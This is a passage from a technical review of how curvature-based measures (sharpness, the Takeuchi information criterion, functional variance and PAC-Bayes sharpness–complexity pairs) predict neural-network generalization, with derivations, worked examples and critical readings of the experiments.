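This multiplies each entry of H by the sizes of the two weights involved. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the entry 0.01 becomes 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, and the entry 100 becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. The mixed entries stay at 1, so the matrix, its trace and its top eigenvalue are the same as before the rescaling. Cheng and colleagues pair these two quantities with complexity, and regard invariance to rescaling as desirable but not enough to make a measure sound.

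### Measuring change in predictions

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, address the more general objection. They measure a change in the weights by how much it alters the network's predicted probabilities. For a small change δ, the standard distance between the old and new predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix. Their information-geometric sharpness is

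IGS = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the loss gradient for example i, and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F, which inverts F in the directions where its eigenvalues are nonzero and is zero in the others. The measure is large when the loss on individual examples changes quickly in directions that barely affect the predictions overall.

Changing coordinates does not affect the measure. If w = 10u, the gradient with respect to u is 10 times as large, so its square is 100 times as large. F also grows by a factor of 100, and the two factors cancel. Jang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and for rescaling.

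They report correlations with the gap in loss of 0.660 on MNIST and 0.610 on CIFAR-10. These are ordinary correlation coefficients, so they aren't directly comparable with Kendall's τ. The plain trace of H, which has neither kind of invariance, reached 0.608 and 0.544 on the same networks. On MNIST it beat all three rescaling-invariant measures they tested alongside their own. For ordinarily trained networks, then, full invariance improved the correlation only slightly.

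It is also debatable whether this measure belongs to the case for sharpness alone, because averaging gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ over the examples gives Tr(F⁺C), which depends on the gradient covariance C. Jang and colleagues themselves note that this closely resembles the Takeuchi information criterion, which has H in place of F.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, sought a new definition partly because Andriushchenko and colleagues had found in 2023 that adaptive sharpness had little or no correlation with generalization in larger modern networks. They argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. They take the Hessian of a single layer, divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute

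Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − q)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^q

A layer's Rényi sharpness is minus the Rényi entropy of its eigenvalues' shares of the trace. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, so an even spectrum counts as flat. The order q, a positive number other than 1, sets how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. For q = 0.5, a layer with eigenvalues 5 and 5 has a Rényi sharpness of −0.69, and one with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has −0.47, so the second counts as sharper even though the traces are equal.

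Multiplying a whole layer by a constant changes all of its eigenvalues by the same factor, so their shares stay the same. The measure is therefore invariant to rescaling between layers, but not to rescaling a single unit, which changes only part of the layer's Hessian. A layer with eigenvalues 500 and 500 also gets the same flatness as one with 5 and 5, even though the same small weight change raises the loss 100 times as much in the first layer. The shifted-loss argument for flat minima therefore doesn't support this definition, and Zhang, Sun and Liu instead derive new bounds on the test loss.

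They trained residual networks and vision transformers (two common types of image classifier) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay. They report that Rényi sharpness had a stronger Kendall correlation with the gap in loss than the trace of H, adaptive sharpness or any other measure they tried. They plotted the result for whichever order q gave the highest correlation, which favours their measure, though they also tried 13 settings of ρ for adaptive sharpness. Their rule for choosing q from the shape of the spectrum, which usually gives 0.5 or 1.5, agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A test on new networks with q fixed in advance would be more convincing.

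### Sharpness-aware minimization

The strongest practical argument for the view is that training for flatness often works. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the usual training loss with the highest loss near the current weights:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε) + λ‖w‖², over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so their method, SAM, approximates it:

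1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Take a step of length ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Return to w and use the second gradient for the update.

Each SAM update takes two gradient computations instead of one. For a fair comparison, Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs use twice as many epochs and kept the better of their two results. On a wide residual network with basic augmentation, SAM reduced test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. On PyramidNet, it reduced CIFAR-100 error from 19.7% to 14.6%. The bound that motivated SAM depends not only on sharpness but also on a term that grows with the norm of the weights, which the method replaces with the λ‖w‖² penalty.

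SAM has done less well in language modelling. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on web text. SAM gave a slightly higher validation loss than the standard optimizer AdamW, despite using twice the computation per step. For small ρ, SAM roughly adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, and the Hessian H determines how that penalty pushes the weights. Singh and colleagues split H into two parts. The first reflects how the loss curves as the logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities) change. The second reflects how the network's function curves as its weights change.

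A network can shrink the logit part just by becoming more confident. With two possible outcomes, this part contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of them. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, whether or not the prediction is right. The two parts contributed about equally to SAM's push towards flatness in image models, but the logit part dominated in language models.

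Singh and colleagues therefore designed Functional-SAM, which uses the shifted weights only to compute how the logits depend on the weights, not how the loss depends on the logits. They also tried preconditioning, which scales the uphill step for each weight using statistics that AdamW already keeps. These are the results for a model with 23.9 million weights:

| Method | Validation loss | Top eigenvalue of H | Trace of H |
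|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

The differences in loss are small but much larger than the variation between repeated runs. SAM found the solution with the lowest top eigenvalue and the worst loss. The trace is a better predictor, ordering five of the six pairs correctly. Supporters of sharpness can reasonably say that the better method found flatter solutions than AdamW, and that SAM failed because it reduced the wrong kind of sharpness. At 1.2 billion weights, preconditioned Functional-SAM still beat AdamW, with a loss of 2.61 against 2.63. But these models never saw the same batch twice, so they had little chance to overfit. The experiment therefore shows that the method lowers the loss on new text, but doesn't show that it narrows the generalization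 gap.

### Why a useful penalty need not rank networks

Even where SAM works well, its success does not show that sharpness can rank finished networks by how well they generalize. Cheng and colleagues distinguish whether penalizing a quantity improves a given training run from whether lower values of it go with better generalization across many trained networks. A quantity that ranks networks well should usually make a promising penalty, but one that works as a penalty need not rank networks well.

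Weight decay is the clearest example of a useful penalty on a quantity that predicts generalization poorly. It penalizes the squared norm of the weights and often improves test performance. Yet rescaling the small ReLU network raises the squared norm from 2 to 100.01 without changing the function, and in Jiang and colleagues' comparison the weight norm ranked networks hardly better than chance. A penalty only has to move the current weights in a helpful direction, with the architecture and data fixed, whereas ranking requires a given value to mean the same thing in networks that differ in depth, optimizer or weight scale.

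Among sharpness measures, too, one that ranks networks better is not always much better for training. Kwon and colleagues found that limiting the largest relative change gave a higher Ψ than limiting the total change (0.626 against 0.429), but that limiting the total change worked better in training. Adaptive sharpness ranked networks far better than ordinary sharpness but was hardly a better penalty. When Jang and colleagues compared SAM with its adaptive version in seven settings, the two methods' test accuracies never differed by more than 0.33 percentage points, and ordinary SAM was slightly ahead in two settings.

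A penalty also affects only the solutions that training can reach. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that solutions from larger datasets tend to be sharp when measured on a smaller dataset. None of the flat minima in its experiments performed as well as these solutions, though none performed as badly as the worst sharp minima. One proposed explanation is that flat minima fill much more of the weight space, so training on the small dataset nearly always ends in one. If so, penalizing sharpness can help by steering training away from bad sharp solutions, even though ranking networks by flatness would still put the best ones near the bottom.

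## The case for combining curvature with gradient noise

A generalization gap exists because the training examples are only a sample. Its size depends on how far the sample shifts the weights from those that would be best for new data, and on how much that shift raises the loss. The Hessian H describes the rise in loss, but estimating the shift also requires the gradient covariance C. If gradients differ strongly between examples, training on another sample of the same size would have produced different weights. The argument for flat minima assumes that the shift is always about the same size. Thomas and colleagues object that it varies and that curvature alone does not determine it.

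Thomas and colleagues used the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC), which Kei Takeuchi published in 1976. The TIC estimates the loss on new data as the training loss plus Tr(H⁻¹C)/n. Murata and colleagues rediscovered it for neural networks in 1994, but Thomas and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that tested it on deep networks.

### Deriving the TIC term

Let L(w) be the training loss, as before, and let R(w) be the expected loss on a new example. The trained weights ŵ minimize L, and the weights w* minimize R. The derivation assumes that each minimum is unique, that the loss is nearly quadratic around it, and that n is large enough for ŵ to be close to w*.

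1. Split the gap into three parts:

   R(ŵ) − L(ŵ) = [R(ŵ) − R(w*)] + [R(w*) − L(w*)] + [L(w*) − L(ŵ)]

The first part is the extra loss on new data from using ŵ instead of w*. The middle part is zero on average, because w* does not depend on which examples are in the sample. The last part is how much lower the training loss is at ŵ than at w*.

2. Find the error in the weights, δ = ŵ − w*. The average training gradient is zero at ŵ. At w* it has some value ḡ, and moving by δ changes it by about Hδ. So ḡ + Hδ ≈ 0, which gives δ ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ.

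3. Find how large that error tends to be. The expected gradient at w* is zero, so ḡ is an average of n random vectors with mean zero and covariance C. Its own covariance is C/n, and that of δ is therefore H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n.

4. Turn the error into a loss. Both R and L are flat at their own minima, so the first and last parts of the gap each equal about ½δᵀHδ. The average of δᵀHδ is the trace of H times the covariance of δ, so each part averages

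   ½ Tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/n = Tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n)

5. Add the two halves to get Tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

*Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) uses the same three-part split, and *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) uses the same covariance for the weight error. Statisticians often work with the total loss over all n examples, without dividing by n. On that scale, each half is about k/2 for a correct model with k parameters, according to *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025).

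If the model is correct, meaning that its predicted distribution can match that of the data, then H = C at w*. H⁻¹C is then the identity matrix, its trace is the number of weights d, and the correction is d/n. This gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 1974. Takeuchi's version replaces d with the trace of H⁻¹C, which depends on the data.

*Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) credits Stone with a second derivation of the same term, which he found in 1977 while studying cross-validation. Removing example i and retraining moves the weights by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, which raises the loss on that example by gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. Averaged over all examples, this increase is Tr(H⁻¹C)/n, with C computed on the training set. The TIC term thus approximates leave-one-out cross-validation without retraining.

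Naganuma and colleagues print a different version of the formula, which contains mistakes. The main text defines the TIC as Tr(H⁻¹C) minus the training loss, and equates the trace with training loss minus expected loss. That difference is normally negative, while the trace is positive, and both formulas lack the factor 1/n. The appendix restores the n and uses log-likelihoods, which gives the gap the right sign, but it omits a minus sign from the definition of H. These mistakes don't affect their correlations, which compare networks trained on the same number of examples. The missing 1/n would matter to anyone adding the trace to a loss, because the correction would be thousands of times too large.

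### A model with one weight

Suppose y = θx + noise, where x² averages 1 and the noise has variance 1. We fit θ to n = 100 examples, using half the squared residual as the loss. H is the average of x², and C is the average of x² times the squared noise. Both equal 1, so the TIC term is 1/100 = 0.01. The table adds two variations.

| Data | H | C | Training loss | Loss on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
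| Noise variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Noise variance 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 0.04 |
| Noise variance 1, inputs ten times larger | 100 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.01 |

Noisier labels make the generalization gap four times as large but leave the curvature H unchanged. AIC's penalty also stays the same, because it depends on the number of weights and the model still has one.

Larger inputs raise both H and C by a factor of 100 but leave the gap unchanged, so a ranking by either matrix alone would wrongly put the third case last. The gap stays the same because steeper curvature also makes the estimate of the weight more precise. The typical error in θ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and ½ × 100 × 0.01² equals ½ × 1 × 0.1². This directly answers the flat-minimum argument. The TIC term also passes the test that Dinh and colleagues set for sharpness, since a change of coordinates at a minimum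 transforms H and C in the same way and the effect cancels.

An example like this proves only that curvature can fail to predict the generalization gap. Thomas and colleagues accept that flatness may still be useful for commonly used networks.

### The first test on neural networks

Thomas and colleagues trained five small architectures: logistic regression, fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers, and two convolutional networks, one with batch normalization. They shrank the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. This kept the network with one hidden layer to about 4,200 weights. They also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples, from 5,000 to 50,000.

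In plots of the gap in loss against the TIC, the points lay close to a line, but against the trace of H they scattered much more. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how large the TIC's advantage was. Part of it may come from the factor 1/n. More training data usually narrows the gap, and the TIC term includes this effect while the trace of H does not, so Tr(H)/n would have been a fairer comparison.

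A smaller experiment followed Neyshabur and colleagues' requirements for a good measure. It used 2,000 SVHN images and a network with one hidden layer, and varied either the number of hidden units, from 8 to 100, or the share of random labels, from none to all. The TIC matched the generalization gap more closely than either the AIC or the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input.

In all these comparisons, Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test data. The comparison with the trace of H was fair, because they computed the trace on test data too, but using test data makes the result easier to obtain. In a two-class network, C grows with the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and F grows with the network's uncertainty about its own prediction. If the network gives one label a probability of 0.99, the ratio of squared error to uncertainty is about 0.01 when that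 label is right and 99 when it is wrong. On test data, C therefore responds strongly to the confident mistakes that also drive up the test loss.

*Flatness After All?* proves that the ratio of error to uncertainty tends to zero on the training set as a network becomes confident of every training label, but grows on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. The TIC term can therefore shrink in the networks that overfit most when it is estimated from the training set.

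### Singular models

The most serious theoretical objection is that deep networks violate the derivation's assumptions. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions, the Fisher matrix F is invertible, and the errors in the fitted weights are approximately normal. Models that fail any of these conditions are singular. Deep networks fail them because swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and rescaling ReLU layers produces a line of equivalent minima.

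The two-weight network w₂ · max(0, w₁x) from the discussion of rescaling shows the difficulty. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves their product almost unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The TIC term is then undefined because H has no inverse.

Thomas and colleagues avoided this by discarding every eigenvalue of H smaller than a thousandth of the largest and inverting the rest. They report that a lower cutoff sometimes made the estimate very noisy and that a higher one led to severe underestimates.

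*A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (Okuno and Yano, 2021) tested such a truncated TIC on linear regression with 1.5 times as many weights as examples and a penalty on large weights. In one setting, the eigenvalues of H fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With 800 examples, the gap multiplied by n was 4.5, but the TIC gave 788 when it kept every nonzero eigenvalue and 278 with a cutoff. Each estimate was roughly the number of directions kept, although most of those directions contributed almost nothing to the gap. The cutoff that Thomas and colleagues used would keep 31 directions here and give an estimate of about 31, which is still about seven times too large.

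This failure comes from how H is inverted, not from combining H with C. An older criterion adds the strength of the weight penalty, α, to every eigenvalue of H before inverting, which gives Tr(C(H + αI)⁻¹)/n. Directions with curvature far below α then contribute almost nothing. Okuno and Yano found that this version behaved much like their own method, which was accurate. *Flatness After All?* likewise uses the weight decay coefficient from training instead of an arbitrary cutoff. However, neither change makes a nonlinear network a regular model.

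### The kernel regime

Naganuma and colleagues reply to the objection by restricting the claim. They argue that the TIC is justified for networks close to the kernel regime, also called the NTK regime after the "neural tangent kernel". As a network becomes wider, each weight needs to move less during training. In the limit, the output stays close to a linear function of the weights:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀)

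where w₀ are the weights before training. Training then resembles linear regression on fixed features, and the kernel, a matrix of dot products between the output gradients of different examples, barely changes. Outside this regime the network learns new features and the kernel changes substantially.

Their theoretical argument has a gap. They argue that F is invertible because it shares its eigenvalues with the kernel matrix, but the two matrices share only their *nonzero* eigenvalues. On a training set, the kernel matrix has one row for each output on each example, while F has one row per weight. The largest network in the study, VGG-16, had ten outputs and about 3,400 weights per training example, so more than 99% of the eigenvalues of its F must be zero. The classical derivation also requires a single minimum, but a linear model with more weights than examples has infinitely many. The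 case for the TIC in this regime therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

These experiments were much larger than the earlier ones, with over 5,000 networks, 12 architectures and four datasets: MNIST, a shrunken version called TinyMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Naganuma and colleagues used neither batch normalization nor data augmentation, since either could move a network away from the kernel regime. They estimated the TIC term on validation data and compared it with the absolute difference between training and test loss. They used d/n, the number of weights per training example, as a rough indicator of closeness to the kernel regime.

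The table gives Kendall's τ between the gap and Tr(C)/Tr(F), a substitute for the TIC term that takes less compute. "Linear" networks have several layers but no activation functions. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output.

| Network and data | d/n | τ without skip connections | τ with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.313 | – |
| 3 layers, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.440 | −0.137 |
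| 3 layers, linear, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.238 | 0.795 |
| 6 layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.708 | 0.870 |
| 6 layers, linear, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.465 | 0.512 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 269 | 0.553 | – |
| 6 layers, linear, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 0.820 | 0.877 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | – | 0.766 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | – | 0.855 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.725 | – |

The combined measure correlates clearly and positively with the gap in every setting with more weights than training examples. On the larger datasets, Tr(H), Tr(F) and Tr(C) individually showed no correlation with the gap, although the paper reports these results only as plots. This difference is the best evidence so far that the combination contains information that its parts lack.

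The pattern is odd under classical theory, which requires many examples per weight. The three-layer TinyMNIST networks had about 50 examples per weight, but the nonlinear ones did worst. Small gaps are hard to rank, but noise alone is unlikely to produce a τ of −0.440.

The rows also differ in many ways besides d/n, so two further tests by Naganuma and colleagues are more informative. Cutting TinyMNIST to 5% of its size raised d/n for the three-layer linear network from 0.02 to 0.36, and τ from 0.238 to 0.622. Widening the nonlinear three-layer network with skip connections raised d/n to 13.9, and τ from −0.137 to 0.656. Both results support the link between d/n and τ, but they don't show that the kernel regime is the cause. Naganuma and colleagues did not measure how much the kernel changed during training, and they say that a large d/n is not sufficient.

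The coefficients may also partly reflect how far training had progressed, a problem that the stopping rule of Jiang and colleagues was meant to prevent. The networks used to compute each coefficient differ only in training settings such as the learning rate. Each trained for a fixed number of epochs, even though the permitted learning rates for ResNet-8 ran from 0.000001 to 10.

Naganuma and colleagues also suggest that large language models have many weights per training example, which would bring them closer to the kernel regime. They cite *Training compute-optimal large language models* by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), but that paper recommends roughly 20 training tokens per weight, and its own model had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Each token is a separate prediction with its own loss, so counting tokens as examples gives a d/n of about 0.05, which is in the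 range of the TinyMNIST networks. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, however, so one could count whole passages instead. With passages of 2,000 tokens, d/n would be about 100. The suggestion depends on what counts as an example, and neither ratio shows that the kernel stays fixed during training.

### Cheaper approximations

For ResNet-8, an exact calculation would take more than 200 terabytes of memory. Naganuma and colleagues therefore combine several shortcuts.

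The first replaces H with F, which is faster to compute because F and C share much of the computation. To save more time, they draw a single random label per image. Thomas and colleagues had already found that using F in place of H lost almost nothing. Naganuma and colleagues claim that the two matrices are exactly equal for ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, which is too strong. The diagonal entries agree, so the traces do too, but entries that link weights in different layers can differ while the network still makes errors. In the two-weight network above, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and a target of 1, H is [4, 3 ; 3, 1] and F is [4, 2 ; 2, 1].

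The next shortcuts simplify the matrices. A block-diagonal version drops all entries that link different layers. A diagonal version drops every off-diagonal entry, then divides each weight's gradient variance by its curvature and adds up the results. The version that needs the least computation divides one trace by the other, Tr(C)/Tr(F).

Unlike the full trace Tr(H⁻¹C), the trace ratio Tr(C)/Tr(H) changes when weights are rescaled. Suppose two weights have curvatures 1 and 1 and gradient variances 1 and 4. The full trace is 1 + 4 = 5, and the ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. If we measure the second weight in units ten times as large, its curvature becomes 100 and its gradient variance 400. The full trace is still 5, but the ratio rises to 401/101, or about 4. *Flatness After All?* adds that the ratio lacks a factor for the number of directions that matter. If C = αH in k directions, the full trace is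 αk, but the ratio is only α. Networks with the same ratio but different k then have different gaps.

The networks trained on TinyMNIST were small enough to compare the approximations with the full calculation. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalization gap, with F in place of H throughout.

| TinyMNIST network | Full matrices | Block-diagonal | Diagonal | Trace ratio |
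|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.380 | 0.372 | −0.230 | −0.313 |
| 3 layers | −0.427 | −0.366 | −0.203 | −0.440 |
| 3 layers, skip connections | 0.175 | 0.244 | −0.128 | −0.137 |
| 3 layers, linear | 0.271 | 0.257 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| 3 layers, linear, skip connections | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

Approximating the TIC does not change the correlation much in the linear networks, but in two of the three nonlinear ones the diagonal version and the trace ratio reverse its sign. Naganuma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that approximation has little effect on the correlation. Their results for ResNet-8 and VGG-16 use only these two approximations, so the high correlations there are more direct evidence for the approximations than for the TIC itself.

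For the two-layer TinyMNIST network, the full calculation with H took 105 seconds on one graphics processor, while the trace ratio took 1.9 seconds. For VGG-16, which has about 134 million weights, the trace ratio took 11 seconds.

Estimating the TIC took little enough compute to use it in a search over training settings. The search used successive halving, which starts many runs and repeatedly drops the least promising. With ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, judging runs by the TIC kept the one that would finish best, while judging them by validation loss kept the one that would finish third. This was a single search on one network and dataset, so the difference could be due to chance. If the search estimated the TIC term on validation data, as the paper's other experiments did, using the TIC did not reduce the number of held-out examples needed.

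### Functional variance

Okuno and Yano answer the singular-model objection in a different way, by estimating the same quantity without inverting H. They start from a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which favours weights that fit the training data well. Draw many sets of weights from it, and record how much the loss on each training example varies between draws. The functional variance is the sum of these variances:

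FV = Σᵢ Var[ℓᵢ(w)]

In a regular model with many examples, the posterior is roughly normal with covariance H⁻¹/n. The loss on example i then has variance gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n, and these variances sum to Tr(H⁻¹C) over all examples. Functional variance (FV) is thus n times the TIC term when the TIC is valid, but it is still defined when H has no inverse. In 2010 the statistician Sumio Watanabe used functional variance to define the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which adds FV/n to the training loss. Naganuma and colleagues agree that WAIC has the better theoretical justification outside the kernel regime, but consider its sampling too much computation for large networks.

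Okuno and Yano reduce that expense with Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take a small step down the gradient of the penalized training loss, and add a little random noise to every weight.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, recording the loss on each training example.
4. Compute the variance of each example's recorded losses, and add the variances up.

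The Langevin version of functional variance requires only first derivatives. In the regression test where the truncated TIC gave 278, the true generalization gap was 4.5, ordinary functional variance gave 4.4, and the Langevin version gave 4.3. Okuno and Yano prove that functional variance is nearly unbiased for linear regression with more weights than examples, if the overall size of the inputs and the true coefficients stays bounded. Their theorem concerns the generalization gap of weights drawn at random from the posterior, which can differ from the gap of a single trained network.

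The proof does not cover nonlinear networks, and the results for them were less accurate. Okuno and Yano tried networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 150 units on artificial data. The Langevin estimate was only 31 to 65% of the true gap with 50 training examples, and 73 to 106% with 1,000. Across seven small real datasets, the rank correlation with cross-validation loss was 0.75 for training loss plus the estimate, compared with −0.75 for training loss alone. The improvement is large, but seven datasets are few, and the test ranked datasets by difficulty rather than networks trained on one dataset.

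In a harder test, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* computed AIC, TIC and WAIC for convolutional networks without using test images. Several of these criteria predicted the generalization gap weakly on ordinary test images but did better on corrupted ones. The paper also tested how well measures could select a network with a small gap on corrupted images. On a scale from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst, information criteria averaged 0.242, compared with 0.394 for random choice and 0.144 for a plain sharpness measure.

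## The case for pairing sharpness with complexity

Other researchers pair sharpness with complexity, meaning the size or capacity of the learned network. They start from theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds, which, unlike the TIC, do not require a single minimum or an invertible Hessian.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random. It involves two probability distributions over the weights, a prior P that must be chosen before seeing the training data and a posterior Q that may depend on the data. Here Q is the distribution of the trained weights plus random noise, and it need not be a Bayesian posterior.

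Cheng and colleagues give a standard version for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

R(Q) ≤ L(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

R(Q) is the expected loss on new data and L(Q) is the training loss, both averaged over draws from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. If the prior already favours weights close to the trained ones, training used little information from the data and is unlikely to have fitted much of the sample's noise. The bound allows a larger gap between R(Q) and L(Q) as the posterior moves further from the prior.

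Neyshabur and colleagues work out a simple case in which the prior and posterior are both normal, with variance σ² for every weight. The prior is centred at zero and the posterior at the trained weights w.

The sharpness term comes from L(Q). Near a minimum, noise ε raises the training loss by about ½εᵀHε. The noise in different weights is independent and has variance σ², so the off-diagonal entries of H average out and the diagonal ones remain:

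L(Q) ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) Tr(H)

The exact rise, L(Q) − L(w), is the expected sharpness.

The complexity term comes from the divergence. For a single weight w, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point x is [x² − (x − w)²]/(2σ²). Under the posterior, x² averages w² + σ² and (x − w)² averages σ², which leaves w²/(2σ²). Adding this up over all the weights gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

Suppose a network has zero training loss, Tr(H) = 10, ‖w‖² = 100 and n = 50,000, and let δ = 0.05:

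| Noise σ | Sharpness term | Complexity term | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Increasing the noise σ raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best σ, the bound is about 0.26. For a network with the same curvature but ‖w‖² = 1,000, the best bound is about 0.55. On this account, two equally sharp networks can have very different guarantees, so sharpness needs to be paired with a measure of complexity.

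### What rescaling does to the pair

Pairing sharpness with complexity also partly answers the rescaling objection. When a ReLU layer's weights are multiplied by α and the next layer's are divided by α, the first layer's contribution to ‖w‖² grows by a factor of α² and its contribution to Tr(H) shrinks by the same factor. Within a layer, rescaling therefore lowers one only by raising the other. The effect on the totals is less simple because the next layer's contributions change in the opposite direction.

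Suppose two layers each contribute 4 to ‖w‖², while the first contributes 4 to Tr(H) and the second contributes 1. Rescaling multiplies the squared weights of the first layer by some factor and divides those of the second by it:

| Factor | ‖w‖² | Tr(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 400.04 | 100.04 |

Rescaling by a factor of 2 lowers the curvature but increases the norm, while a factor of 100 increases both. The same happened to the two-weight network in the discussion of rescaling. Although rescaling cannot make both quantities arbitrarily small, it can make both arbitrarily large, so a network that generalizes well can still have high curvature and a large norm.

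Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show that rescaling can likewise increase KL(Q‖P) without limit while leaving the function unchanged. To counter this, they search for the rescaling that minimizes the divergence. On fully connected MNIST networks and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, this typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half. Some bounds on the error fell from above 1, where a bound rules nothing out, to below 1.

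### The experiments of 2017

Neyshabur and colleagues proposed the pairing after finding that sharpness failed one of their own requirements. They trained a convolutional network (VGG) on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels, and computed Keskar's sharpness measure. Random labels gave higher sharpness than true labels in larger networks, as required, but lower sharpness in smaller ones. The paper attributes the reversal to network size but describes training a single architecture on subsets of the data, so small training sets may be the cause instead.

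They then varied the amount of noise and plotted expected sharpness against the divergence for each network. The curves were clearly lower for true labels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, networks trained on random labels had larger norms. Adding training examples also raised the curves much more for random labels, which makes sense because the network has to memorize every example.

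A second test compared networks that fit the same data but generalize differently. Each was trained on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network classified the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone predicted this rise poorly. At equal expected sharpness, the networks that generalized worse had larger norms. However, norms alone also tracked the test error, so it is unclear how much sharpness added.

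The joint measure of sharpness and complexity failed a third test. In two-layer networks trained on MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and adding more kept reducing the test error. The joint measure also fell, but only up to 128 units. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that their measures did not fully explain generalization. They also presented their evidence only as plots, without correlations or error rates.

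### Sixteen pairs of measures

Jiang and colleagues tested formulas that merge sharpness and complexity into one measure, and these predicted generalization no better than sharpness alone. To find out whether the merging caused this, Cheng and colleagues kept the two factors separate and paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, for sixteen pairs in total.

Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian. These are infinitesimal measures, meaning that they describe only very small weight changes. The other two are finite-scale versions. The finite-scale trace is

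E[L(w + σε) − L(w)] / σ²

where each εᵢ is |wᵢ| times a standard normal draw. As σ shrinks to zero, this tends to half the adaptive trace. In the main experiments σ is 0.5, so a typical change is half the size of the weight. The finite-scale top eigenvalue looks for the worst direction instead of averaging over random ones.

The size of a perturbation can matter a great deal once a network is confident. Consider a two-class model in which the correct class leads by a − b logits, with a = 20 and b = 10. The loss is about 0.00005. If a falls by half and b rises by half, the lead becomes −5, which flips the prediction and raises the loss to about 5. The Hessian's p(1 − p) factor, described in the discussion of SAM, is tiny at the original point, so an estimate based on the Hessian gives a rise of only about 0.005 and does not reveal the flip.

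The first three complexity measures are the weight norm ‖w‖, the path norm, and the product of stretch factors from the spectral bound. Cheng and colleagues adjust the last two for depth.

The fourth, the function norm, measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. It is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, after each image's average logit is subtracted. For one image with logits 5, 2 and −1, the centred values are 3, 0 and −3, and the norm is √18, or about 4.2. Changing the weights without changing the function leaves the norm the same. Cheng and colleagues motivate it as a stand-in for the divergence between prior and posterior *functions*, under strong simplifying assumptions such as normally distributed outputs with equal variances.

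### The Pareto contradiction rate

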